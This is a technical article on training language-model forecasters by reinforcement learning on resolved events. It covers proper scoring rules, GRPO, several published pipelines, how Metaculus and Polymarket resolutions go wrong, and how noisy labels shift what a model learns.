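# Training forecasting and outcome-rewarded models on noisily resolved ground truth

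## How models are trained on resolved events

A forecast here is a probability assigned to a specific future event, such as a 30% chance that two countries sign a ceasefire by March. Meteorologists derive such numbers from long series of measurements. Forecasters in politics and business rarely have comparable data, so they read the news, look for similar past cases and use their judgement. Since 2025 several groups have trained large language models for this kind of forecasting by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards those with higher rewards. The model states a probability without seeing how the event turned out, and a formula then calculates the reward by comparing that probability with the recorded answer.

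Much of the appeal of training on resolved events is that the labels are easy to get. Good written reasoning about the future is scarce, but the news settles many questions every day. However, each label is a written record of an event, and that record can be wrong, disputed or impossible to make.

### Questions, criteria and resolvers

Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, define a forecasting task on an event as a question with a resolution criterion (the rule for deciding the answer) and a resolution date. The criterion often narrows the question considerably. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, give the example of whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The criterion requires a written agreement, signed by authorised representatives of both governments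 and confirmed by official sources or major international news outlets. An informal understanding or a unilateral pause does not count, so the correct answer could be No even if all fighting stopped.

The resolver is the person, group or system that applies the criterion. It may be an employee of a forecasting site, a committee, a vote among holders of a crypto token, or another language model. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a resolver built from language models. Three agents running Gemini 3 Pro search the web and each give a verdict, and a fourth agent running a different model steps in when they disagree. The estimated error rate is about 5%. Some questions have no answer under their own criteria, for instance because a government shutdown stopped the agency that publishes the relevant figure.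 These questions should be annulled, or cancelled.

The event outcome $y$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The recorded resolution $z$ is the answer the resolver wrote down, coded the same way. The two usually agree, and a resolution error is a case where they differ.

### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster reports probability $p$ that $y = 1$. Two formulas dominate the training of forecasters, both written here as rewards, so that higher is better:

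$$S_{\text{Brier}}(p,y) = -(p-y)^2, \qquad S_{\log}(p,y) = y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p).$$

The Brier score was introduced by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no incentive for "playing the system". His version summed the squared errors for both rain and no rain, so its values ran from 0 to 2, twice those of the modern binary form. Papers usually report the Brier score without a minus sign, so lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 and a log score of −0.693, which are useful baselines for reading results.

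What makes these formulas suitable is a property called propriety. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if reporting one's true belief maximises the expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Let $q$ be the probability that $y = 1$. For the Brier reward the expected value is

$$-q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2 = -(p-q)^2 - q(1-q),$$

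and since the last term does not contain $p$, the best report is $p = q$. For the log reward the expected value is $q\log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$. Its derivative, $q/p - (1-q)/(1-p)$, is positive below $q$ and negative above it, so the peak is again at $p = q$ and nowhere else.

Some plausible-looking rewards don't encourage forecasters to report the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who reports probability $p$ could receive a reward of $p$ if the event happens and $1-p$ if it does not. The expected reward is linear in $p$, so a forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely does best by reporting 100%. A model trained on this reward would learn to state certainty.

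The leftover term $q(1-q)$ comes from outcome chance, the uncertainty that remains given everything known at the time. At $q = 0.7$, even a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Outcome chance is also why forecasting needs so many questions. As Bosse and colleagues point out, each resolved question is a single draw from a distribution, and one draw gives little evidence about whether 70% was a better forecast than 60%.

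The log rule penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier rule. If a model gives 0.1% to an event that then happens, its loss is 0.998 under the Brier rule and 6.9 under the log rule. At exactly 0%, the log loss is infinite, so groups that train on the log score keep $p$ away from 0 and 1.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events given a 30% probability, for example, about 30% should happen. Calibration is usually summarized by expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, forecasts are sorted into bins, typically ten. The gap between the average forecast and the frequency of Yes is measured in each bin, and the gaps are averaged in proportion to the number of forecasts. A forecaster can have a low ECE and still be poor at telling likely events from unlikely ones. In the held-out questions of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5%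 resolved Yes, so a program that answered 28.5% every time would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.204, despite giving every question the same forecast.

### From a score to a training signal

The training method comes from mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second network trained to imitate human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Adapting the method to forecasting means replacing the pass-or-fail check with a proper scoring rule and using the question's resolution as the reference answer.

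Most of these systems then update the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the DeepSeekMath project. For each question the model samples a group of $G$ rollouts, each a separate chain of reasoning that ends in a probability. Rollout $i$ earns reward $R_i$, and its advantage is that reward minus the group average:

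$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

The update makes every token in a rollout more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage compares a rollout only with others on the same question, so when all of them score badly on a hard question, the update does not make them all less likely.

A group of four with the Brier reward shows the arithmetic:

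| Forecast $p$ | Reward if label is 1 | Advantage if label is 1 | Advantage if label is 0 | Average advantage if 60% of labels are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.64 | −0.34 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | −0.36 | −0.06 | +0.14 | +0.02 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +0.14 | −0.06 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.34 | +0.02 |

The signal from any single question is crude. If the label is 1, the rollout with the highest forecast gets the largest advantage, whether or not the evidence justified that forecast. The 0.6 forecast earns the highest average reward only over many similar questions. The two middle columns also show that flipping one label reverses the sign of every advantage in this symmetric group.

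Subtracting the group's average reward preserves propriety. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *AlphaBet* that, for a fixed body of evidence, the subtraction multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/G$ (three quarters for a group of $G = 4$) without changing its direction. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, but forecasting researchers now tend to drop this step because it can distort the probabilities.

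### One pipeline in full

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, January 2026), a study from the company Lightning Rod Labs, describes a complete system of this kind. The system starts from a corpus of English-language news with publishers' timestamps. It freezes the corpus at a cutoff date and uses only articles from before that date to generate a yes-or-no question about an event due to resolve later. The forecasting model receives only those same earlier articles. The training forecasts are dated from July 2024 to the end of January 2025.

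The study requires every training event to resolve after the model's knowledge cutoff, because the model's weights could otherwise contain the answer even when later articles are hidden. This requirement is hard to check for the study's model, Qwen3-32B. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Qwen3 models have no official cutoff date and, when prompted for one, mostly output October 2023 or June 2024. If those dates are right, the study meets the requirement, though narrowly.

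A second language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, resolves each question by reading news from after the cutoff and deciding whether the event occurred. The study treats this resolver's mistakes as noise because its weights are frozen and it is never given the forecasts. The pipeline discards examples that the resolver cannot resolve with high confidence, which leaves 5,120 training questions. The forecaster produces four rollouts for each question. Each rollout's reward is the log score of its probability, which is clipped to between 0.001 and 0.999. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.

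The tests use forecasts dated February 2025 or later. One test set has 500 synthetic questions from the same pipeline, and the other has 293 questions that people wrote for Metaculus, a forecasting site.

| Model | Metaculus: log | Brier | ECE | Synthetic: log | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −0.721 | 0.247 | 0.218 | −0.717 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | −0.700 | 0.239 | 0.229 | −0.705 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
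| Qwen3-235B | −0.683 | 0.211 | 0.191 | −0.714 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | −0.574 | 0.179 | 0.104 | −0.598 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

The trained model beats a model from the same family seven times its size on every measure. The study's headline figure, a 27% improvement in Brier score, is for Metaculus, and the improvement on the synthetic set is 19%. Taking the median of seven samples from the untrained model improves the log score a little but makes calibration slightly worse, so averaging out random variation does not explain the result.

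Untrained Qwen3-32B, however, barely beats a constant 50% forecast on the Brier score and does worse than that on the log score. Some of the improvement may simply come from the model learning to be less confident and to predict "No" more often. In the follow-up, Turtel and colleagues trained a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions, 27% of which had resolved Yes. Their results also suggest this explanation, since the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than before. The untrained model already scored 0.186, and training with the Brier reward brought this to 0.165, still a real gain of about 11%. The log reward did practically as well.

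### Other designs

A year earlier, the same company had tried the idea on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where traders buy and sell contracts on events. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 of these questions, then added roughly 100,000 machine-generated ones. The model saw each question once, in date order, with headlines from before the forecast date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. The best version used ReMax, a relative of GRPO that subtracts a learned baseline instead of the group mean. With seven samples combined, it scored 0.190 on 1,265 later Polymarket questions, better than OpenAI's o1 (0.202) and the untrained model (0.215) but well short of the market's own prices (0.151).

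Chandak and colleagues mostly avoided yes-or-no questions because a guess is right half the time, so bad reasoning often earns a reward. Their model, OpenForecaster, answers open-ended questions, such as who will become prime minister of Ukraine, and gives the probability that its answer is right. One language model wrote questions from about 248,000 news articles, copying each answer word for word from the article. A second model removed flawed questions and rewrote those that gave the answer away, leaving about 52,000. During training, a small third model judges whether the forecaster's answer means the same as the recorded one.

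The reward is a Brier-type score plus a point for a correct answer. Without this bonus, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples; with it, the rate fell to about 4%. Because the bonus does not depend on the stated probability, the model still maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence in the answer it chooses. On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, the 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B. *Curating the Future*, the later conference version, stresses that training on the unfiltered questions made models worse.

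*Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a March 2026 guest post for Thinking Machines by the forecasting company Mantic, describes Mantic's system. Research agents gather material on each question, and GPT-OSS-120B then turns it into a probability. Mantic trained only this second stage, on about 10,000 machine-generated questions with groups of eight rollouts. Training was more stable with the Brier score as the reward than with the log score, perhaps because the Brier score is bounded, so Mantic preferred it. On a 2025 Metaculus tournament, where a constant 50% forecast scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models it was compared with. A constant forecast of 18.8%, the previous tournament's rate of Yes, would have scored 22.3, so the model had learned more than the base rate. Without the research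 and the forecasting tools, training added only 3 points.

### What enters the reward

Write $x$ for the information available when the model makes its forecast. Then $q(x)$ is the probability that $y = 1$ given $x$, and $r(x)$ is the probability that $z = 1$ given $x$. Two error rates connect the outcome with the record:

$$e_0 = P(z=1 \mid y=0), \qquad e_1 = P(z=0 \mid y=1).$$

If $e_1 = 0.1$, for example, one in ten events that did happen goes down as No.

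The papers mostly use one symbol for both the actual outcome and the recorded label. *Future-as-Label* defines $y$ as the realised outcome but sets it to Gemini's verdict. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system whose agents forecast the next day's events every evening. It defines the label as whether the event actually occurs, but a day later the system stores whatever its scripts retrieve from the source websites. The Polymarket studies use the market's settlement as the label. OpenForecaster's label consists of a phrase from a news article and a small model's judgement of whether the forecaster's answer matches that phrase.

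All of these systems compute the reward from $p$ and $z$, without using $y$. The proofs of propriety still hold with $z$ in place of $y$, so the forecast with the highest average reward is $r(x)$, regardless of $q(x)$.

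## How resolutions go wrong, and how often

The gap between $r(x)$ and $q(x)$ depends on the size and kind of mistakes in the record. "Wrong resolution" covers at least four situations. In two of them, the question has no event outcome $y$, but the resolver records an answer anyway.

### Four situations

In the simplest kind of error, the event is clear but the resolver records it wrongly. Suppose a question asks whether a ministry will publish a tender by the end of the year. The ministry publishes it on 20 December, but the resolver misses the notice and writes No. The true outcome is $y = 1$ and the recorded outcome is $z = 0$, and anyone who finds the notice can correct the record.

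Other questions should be annulled. Suppose a question is about whether October's official unemployment rate will exceed 4.5%, but a government shutdown prevents the agency from producing the figure. There was still a true unemployment rate that month, but the question is about the published rate, so $y$ has no value and resolving the question as either Yes or No would be wrong.

People also argue about wording. Often one reading fits the text better, and then a contested resolution is still either right or wrong. Suppose a question asks whether a minister will leave office by June, and in May she announces that she will go in July. Some forecasters will say the announcement counts as leaving, but she still holds the office at the deadline, so $y = 0$.

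Sometimes neither reading is better. Suppose the question is whether two armies will "clash", and border guards throw stones at each other. Two careful resolvers could give opposite answers without either making a mistake, so $y$ does not exist. This is harder to spot than the missing unemployment rate, because a resolver who looks for the rate will find that it isn't there, but one who reads "clash" in one way will just answer, probably with confidence.

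| Situation | Does $y$ exist? | Correct record | What a Yes or No label means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear event, recorded wrongly | Yes | The opposite answer | A resolution error |
| Question that needs annulment | No | Annulled | An answer to an unanswerable question |
| Wording dispute, one better reading | Yes, on that reading | The answer on that reading | Correct, or a resolution error |
| Wording dispute, no better reading | No | Annulled | The resolver's choice of reading |

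The error rates $e_0$ and $e_1$ are conditional on $y$, so they cover only the rows where $y$ exists and exclude any unanswerable question that was resolved Yes.

Whether a resolution is wrong also depends on whether the question is about the world or about a source. Under Metaculus's rules, a question on how many votes a candidate wins according to the US Electoral College tracks what that body decides, while a question on COVID-19 deaths according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses the agency's count as an approximation to the truth. If the CDC's count were too low, a resolver who copied it would make a resolution error on a question about deaths, but not on a question about the CDC's count. Metaculus concedes that in many cases it is unclear which kind of question was intended.

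### What Metaculus does with unanswerable questions

Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus, and they can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. They choose Ambiguous when it is unclear what happened, for example because news reports conflict, and Annulled when what happened is clear but the question is not. Metaculus doesn't score questions resolved in either of these two ways. It introduced Annulled only in April 2023, so older questions of both types are labeled Ambiguous.

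The difference matters for training because an annulled question has no $y$ to recover. If reports conflict about whether a commander died in an air strike, $y$ still exists, since he is either dead or alive. But no resolver can establish it, so the label is best treated as missing.

Metaculus describes three common reasons for annulling a question: the criteria don't cover what happened, an unstated assumption fails (for example, that a data source will keep its method), or the question can realistically resolve Yes but not No. The third flaw would affect, for example, a question on whether evidence will ever emerge that a certain official leaked a document. Evidence could settle it as Yes, but there is no date on which the absence of evidence would settle it as No. If annulment is the only alternative to Yes, a forecaster loses nothing by answering 100%. A training pipeline that drops annulled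 questions has the same problem, because every remaining question of this type is labeled Yes.

The site compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two people read the criteria carefully and reasonably interpret them differently, one of them will get a bad score "through no fault of their own". Administrators therefore follow the written text where they can, and annul the question where the text gives no clear answer. They may replace a defunct source with an equivalent one and clarify a question while it is still open. For a few unusually important questions, the criteria name a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the answer.

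Administrators also sometimes change a resolution after discovering a mistake. A dataset that copied the original resolution keeps the error unless its owners check again.

### An audit of an automated resolver

To measure the error rate of their language-model resolver, Bosse and colleagues paid an expert forecaster to resolve a random sample of 100 of its 1,499 questions by hand. The system had resolved the full set in January 2026 as 436 Yes, 1,058 No and 5 annulled. The forecaster found four mistakes in the sample. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions the system had answered should have been annulled.

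The study's estimate is 4.9% and not 4% because the calculation starts from a uniform prior, which treats every error rate between 0 and 100% as equally likely before the check. With $k$ errors in $n$ checks, the mean of the updated distribution is

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2} = \frac{5}{102} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The 95% interval for the resolver's error rate runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, or from about one error in 60 questions to about one in ten.

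The sample's estimates of $e_0$ and $e_1$ are even less certain. The forecaster judged 97 of the 100 questions answerable, and the system got two of those wrong. With the same prior, that gives an error rate of about 3% on answerable questions, with an interval from 0.6% to 7.2%. If the share of Yes answers matched the full set, about 28 of the 97 events happened, and the system missed one of them. The interval for $e_1$ is then about 0.8% to 18%. For $e_0$, with one mistake in about 69, it is about 0.3% to 7.7%. These estimates provide very little basis for setting the two rates in a correction formula.

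A bigger audit would be slow. The manual checks took 13 minutes each on average, even with AI assistance, and the hardest took up to 55. Estimating an error rate near 5% to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 checks, or nearly 400 hours. The reference answers also came from a single expert, so the audit can't detect a mistake that the expert and the system both made.

Missed annulments look like the more regular weakness. The forecaster annulled 3 of the 100 questions, but the system had annulled only one of them. One of the three needed data whose collection a US government shutdown had halted. For the other two, the sources the criteria allowed did not publish the necessary data. Bosse and colleagues estimate from this that 3.9% of their questions need annulment (interval 1.1% to 8.4%). That would be about 58 questions across the full set, compared with the 5 the system annulled.

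Much of this gap comes from the resolver's design. The three Gemini 3 Pro agents would not have annulled any questions. All five annulments came from the tiebreaker, Claude Opus 4.5, which saw only the 131 disputed questions. If all three agents give the same answer to an unanswerable question, it never reaches the tiebreaker.

Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical annulment rate of about 8% on Metaculus, and conclude that their automated questions match or exceed human-written ones in quality. The evidence for "exceed" is thin, because the interval around their estimate includes 8% and the comparison depends on whether the Metaculus figure counts Ambiguous resolutions. In a different, less favorable check, outside forecasters rejected 12 of the 149 generated questions they rated (8.1%) as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

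The system also filtered the questions heavily before they were resolved. It began with 14,073 and kept only those that its checking agents gave top marks for quality, clarity and ease of automatic resolution. A pipeline would probably make more errors if it had looser filters or a weaker resolver, such as the single Gemini-2.5-Flash model that labelled the training questions in the Lightning Rod Labs study.

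Some mistakes happen because most current agents struggle to use search forms, open content that loads only after a click, and extract specific values from long PDFs. Gemini 3 Pro also tends to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allow the source. One question asked whether the US Department of Transportation would list any road-safety grants on its awards pages between mid-October and the end of December. Gemini looked at the current page, noticed a "last updated" date inside that period, and answered. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

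If the United States attacked Greenland, everyone would hear about it, so an empty search is good evidence for No. It is weak evidence for obscure events, such as a technical notice or an addition to a sanctions list. A resolver that treats an empty search as a No will miss such events when they do happen, which raises $e_1$ for obscure questions. The audit is far too small to measure how much $e_1$ differs between obscure and prominent questions.

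### How Polymarket settles a question

Several of the training sets in the previous section used questions from Polymarket, where money depends on the answer. Polymarket relies on UMA, a blockchain-based system that accepts a proposed answer unless somebody objects. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the process from blockchain records up to 30 November 2025. It works as follows:

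1. When a market is set up, a program on the blockchain stores the question and its rules and sends UMA a request for an answer. The request usually waits for days, because the event has yet to happen.
2. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a bond, a deposit that backs the claim. Newer versions of the system can restrict proposals to an approved list of addresses.
3. A challenge window opens. If nobody disputes the proposal before the window closes, the proposal becomes final.
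4. In all but the oldest version, a first dispute normally resets the question. The program creates a new request, and somebody makes a new proposal, typically within 5 to 50 minutes.
5. If somebody disputes the new proposal as well, the question can go to a vote of people who hold UMA's token, with votes weighted by the number of tokens. Settlement typically comes about three to four days after this second dispute.
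6. The program pays the holders of Yes shares the full amount, nothing, or half.

The half payment is for questions whose answer is unknown, and it is the closest this process comes to annulment. It happens only if somebody proposes it or voters choose it. If a proposer answers Yes to an unanswerable question and nobody objects, the recorded answer is Yes. A binary training set also can't represent a half, so its builders must drop the markets that paid half or label them Yes or No.

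The rules can change while a market is open. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from question creators, affecting 1,350 questions, and most arrived after the request was created but before anyone had proposed an answer. This complicates training a model on old forecast dates, because the label may answer a slightly different question if the prompt uses the original wording, and the prompt may reveal events after the forecast date if it includes the clarification.

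### Why a dispute rate is not an error rate

Disputes are rare. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) identifies 2,358 disputed markets, less than 1% of those settled through UMA. Its records up to 1 September 2026 contain 4,334 disputes and 2,122,993 settlements, or about two disputes per thousand settlements. One market can have several disputes. Nechepurenko's earlier, smaller dataset contains 1,604 disputes and 159,447 proposals, or about ten disputes per thousand proposals.

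It is tempting to read these numbers as saying that Polymarket gets at least 99% of its questions right. But if $D$ is the event that somebody disputes a market, the error rate is

$$P(\text{error}) = P(D)\,P(\text{error}\mid D) + P(\text{no } D)\,P(\text{error}\mid \text{no } D).$$

With $P(D)$ at 1%, the first term can contribute at most one percentage point, so the overall error rate depends almost entirely on how often undisputed answers are wrong, which a count of disputes doesn't measure. The overall rate would be at most 1% if undisputed answers were never wrong, and about 5% if they were wrong as often as the answers in Bosse and colleagues' audit.

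Undisputed answers can be wrong because a challenger has to notice the mistake and think it worth contesting. Perhaps nobody checks a market with only a few hundred dollars at stake. Errors should be less common on large markets, where the losing side has a strong incentive to check, but this expectation isn't based on measured error rates.

A disputed proposal can still be correct, as Nechepurenko points out. Some are only premature, as when somebody proposes Yes before the rules allow an answer, a challenger objects, and the market later settles as Yes. Jia and colleagues blur this distinction when they refer to "wrong-case" markets in their analysis of disputes, since their definition of an at-risk market requires only a dispute. They do show that traders regard the outcome as open. In 2,347 of these markets, trading continued in the 24 hours after the risk event, so some people were betting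 on the dispute itself.

The rate at which Polymarket's first proposals match final settlements is also a weak measure of accuracy. Between September and November 2025, the two matched in 99.8% to 99.9% of the settled markets that Nechepurenko examined on the newest version of the system. An unchallenged proposal automatically becomes the settlement, so the two match whether or not the answer is true. The figure therefore measures how rarely the process overturns a proposal. It doesn't show that Polymarket's proposers are more accurate than the language-model resolver, whose 4.9% error rate in the audit came from comparing each answer with an independent check.

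Dispute rates also depend heavily on which markets are in the sample. Challengers disputed 2.6% of first proposals on one older version of Polymarket's system, but only 0.3% on the newest version in Nechepurenko's data. Better proposals may explain part of the drop, but so may a larger share of easy questions. In Jia and colleagues' data, sports and cryptocurrency markets far outnumber political ones, and most of the cryptocurrency markets are about whether a price will reach a threshold or fall in a range. Adding many such markets lowers the average dispute rate, but a question about a peace treaty is still just as hard to resolve.

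### Two disputes from 2026

Strategy, a company known for its large bitcoin holdings, sold 32 bitcoin, but the market on whether it would sell was recorded as No. Whether this was a resolution error depends on the market's criterion. If any sale before the deadline counted, and this one happened in time, then $y = 1$ and the record is wrong. If the criterion required public confirmation by the deadline, a sale that became public only later would leave $y = 0$, and the record would be correct.

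The dispute over a peace deal between the United States and Iran involved far more money, and the facts were harder to interpret. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that by 15 June the two governments had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. According to *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*, 杨's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the terms required an agreement to state that the military conflict had ended or would end permanently, and expressly excluded temporary ceasefires.

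Somebody proposed resolving to Yes on the night of Sunday 14 June, and holders of UMA's token quickly challenged the proposal. They objected that nobody had yet signed a document, and that it was unclear whether the agreement ended hostilities permanently because it reopened the strait for only 60 days. Supporters of Yes cited Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, who had described the agreement as an immediate and permanent end to military operations. One contract alone, on whether the countries would reach a deal by Monday 15 June, had attracted $66 million in trading.

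The market resolved as Yes. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт* (2026) reports nearly $480 million in total bets and 565 participants in the UMA vote. A losing trader calculated that seven large holders had controlled more than half of the votes. The losers argued that the memorandum was temporary because it committed both sides to 60 days of talks towards a final agreement. They also said Polymarket had not answered their complaints and that they intended to go to court.

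The reports disagree about when the two sides signed. NEWSru.co.il dates the memorandum to 14 June but the official signing to 17 June. 杨 reported on the Monday that the signing was planned for Friday, in Switzerland. If the contract with the 15 June deadline required a signed agreement, and the signing took place on 17 June, the correct answer was No, even if the memorandum ended the war for good. If an announced agreement was enough, the signing date doesn't matter, and the answer depends only on what "permanent" means.

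That second issue is less clear-cut than the losing traders suggest. An agreement can end hostilities permanently and still leave other matters for later talks, so the 60-day period does not by itself make it a temporary ceasefire. But Sharif's description is a politician's summary, and the contract depended on what the agreement itself stated. Yes was the better reading if the memorandum explicitly committed the parties to ending the fighting permanently, and No was better if it only suspended the fighting during negotiations. If its language supported both readings, the vote settled a question that had no correct answer.

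The contracts with different deadlines shared this problem, because a later deadline would remove the doubt about the signing date but not about permanence. Each contract would look like a separate label in a training set, but one misreading of "permanent" could make several of the labels wrong.

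## Chance in the world and error in the record

A training label for a forecast is noisy even when the resolver makes no mistakes, because an event with a 70% chance of happening is still labeled 1 or 0. Resolver mistakes add a second kind of noise. A single label isn't enough to tell the two apart, since a surprising Yes could be a mistake or an unlikely event that happened. The noise from chance averages out over many questions, but resolver mistakes change the probability that the model learns.

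### From q(x) to r(x)

If a model cannot distinguish between 100 questions, each with a true probability of 70%, about 70 of the labels will be 1 and 30 will be 0. A proper scoring rule then gives a forecast of 0.7 the best average score over the 100 questions, so chance in the outcomes leaves the optimal forecast at $q(x)$.

Now suppose the resolver gets 5% of answers wrong in each direction. On average, of the 70 events that happened, it records 66.5 as Yes, and it records 1.5 of the other 30 as Yes. That makes 68 Yes labels, so the best forecast is now 0.68.

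In general, a Yes label can be a correct record of an event that happened or a false record of one that did not:

$$r(x) = (1-e_1)\,q(x) + e_0\,(1-q(x)) = e_0 + (1-e_0-e_1)\,q(x).$$

This assumes that errors are random, meaning that once $y$ is fixed, the chance of a mistake doesn't depend on anything else about the question. The Brier and log scores are proper for recorded labels too, so the model does best under either score by reporting $r$.

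| True probability $q$ | Learned, with $e_0=e_1=0.05$ | Learned, with $e_0=0.01$, $e_1=0.15$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.068 | 0.027 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.430 |
| 0.60 | 0.590 | 0.514 |
| 0.98 | 0.932 | 0.833 |

Equal error rates pull every forecast towards 50%. The error rates in the last column are closer to those of a resolver that records a No when its search finds nothing, and so misses many events that happened. They pull forecasts towards $e_0/(e_0+e_1)$, about 6%, and lower a 60% forecast to about 50%.

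Resolution errors distort forecasts of rare events the most, in relative terms. Of 1,000 events with a 2% chance, about 20 happen, and a resolver with a 5% error rate in each direction records 19 of them as Yes. It also records 49 of the 980 non-events as Yes, so 72% of the Yes labels are wrong. A model trained on these labels learns to predict 6.8%, more than three times the true chance. This raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0023 per question, a difference few evaluations would detect. The expected log loss rises by a quarter, from 0.098 to 0.123.

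### Ranking, calibration and more data

$r$ is a linear function of $q$ with slope $1-e_0-e_1$. If the error rates add up to less than 1, the slope is positive, so more likely events still get higher forecasts. If they add up to exactly 1, every question has the same $r$ and the labels carry no information. If they add up to more than 1, the slope is negative and more likely events get lower forecasts.

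Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, work out what this means for AUC, a common measure of ranking. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that did not. Let $\alpha$ be the share of Yes labels that are wrong and $\beta$ the share of No labels that are wrong. Then

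$$\text{AUC}_{\text{recorded}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{true}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}.$$

If 30% of events happen and the resolver makes 5% errors each way, a true AUC of 0.80 is measured as about 0.76. Every forecaster's AUC shrinks by the same rule, so given enough questions, the better ranker on the recorded labels is also the better ranker on the true outcomes. Menon and colleagues also tested this by flipping training labels at random, 100 times per setting, and checking the results on clean test data. On a spam-detection dataset, AUC fell from 97.5% to 95.1% when they flipped 20% of the positive labels and 40% of the negative ones. On a handwritten-digit dataset, it fell by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

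These results depend on the errors being random. Suppose an obscure event has a 60% chance and the resolver misses 30% of such events, while a prominent event has a 50% chance and the resolver misses only 2%. With $e_0 = 0.01$ for both, the model learns 42% for the obscure event and 50% for the prominent one, so it ranks them in the wrong order even though the error rates add up to far less than 1 in each case. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) extends the ranking guarantee to some error rates that vary from case to case, but only where $r$ still rises with $q$.

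Even random errors in the record make a trained model miscalibrated to what actually happens. The model is calibrated to the record instead, so when it forecasts 6.8%, the resolver records Yes 6.8% of the time. If the same resolver also labels the test set, the model's expected calibration error will be close to zero, and a forecaster who correctly answers 2% for the same events will look overconfident.

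Adding more questions doesn't close the gap between $r$ and $q$. The average label over $n$ comparable questions varies around $r$ with variance $r(1-r)/n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows, but the gap stays the same. The squared gap exceeds the variance once there are about 28 comparable questions for the 2% event, and about 34 for the 60% event in the last column of the table. Beyond that, the resolver's mistakes add more error than chance does. For the 2% event, another 10,000 questions would only make the model more consistent in answering 6.8%.

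### Why the labels alone can't separate chance from error

If the builders of a training set knew $e_0$ and $e_1$, they could invert the formula and recover $q$. It is tempting to estimate the error rates from the labels themselves, but the labels only reveal $r$. Imagine a large dataset with two groups of questions, one with 6.8% Yes labels and the other with 93.2%. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

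| Error rate in each direction | True chance, first group | True chance, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 2% | 98% |
| 6.8% | 0% | 100% |

All the uncertainty comes from the world in the first row, where the resolver is perfect, and from the resolver in the last row, where the outcomes are certain. Collecting more labels, however many, would not help determine which row is correct.

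The overall rate of Yes has the same problem. The labels alone don't show whether the recorded rate is too high or too low. In the held-out questions of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of labels were Yes. If their resolver mislabeled 5% of events and 5% of non-events, the true rate was about 26%. If it mislabeled 15% of events and 1% of non-events, the true rate was about 33%.

Noisy data do set some limits on the error rates. Since $q$ is between 0 and 1, $e_0$ can't exceed the lowest value of $r$ in the dataset, and $e_1$ can't exceed 1 minus the highest. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) calls this situation partial identifiability. *Dual T* (2020) notes that noisy data alone can't determine the error rates without some knowledge of the true labels.

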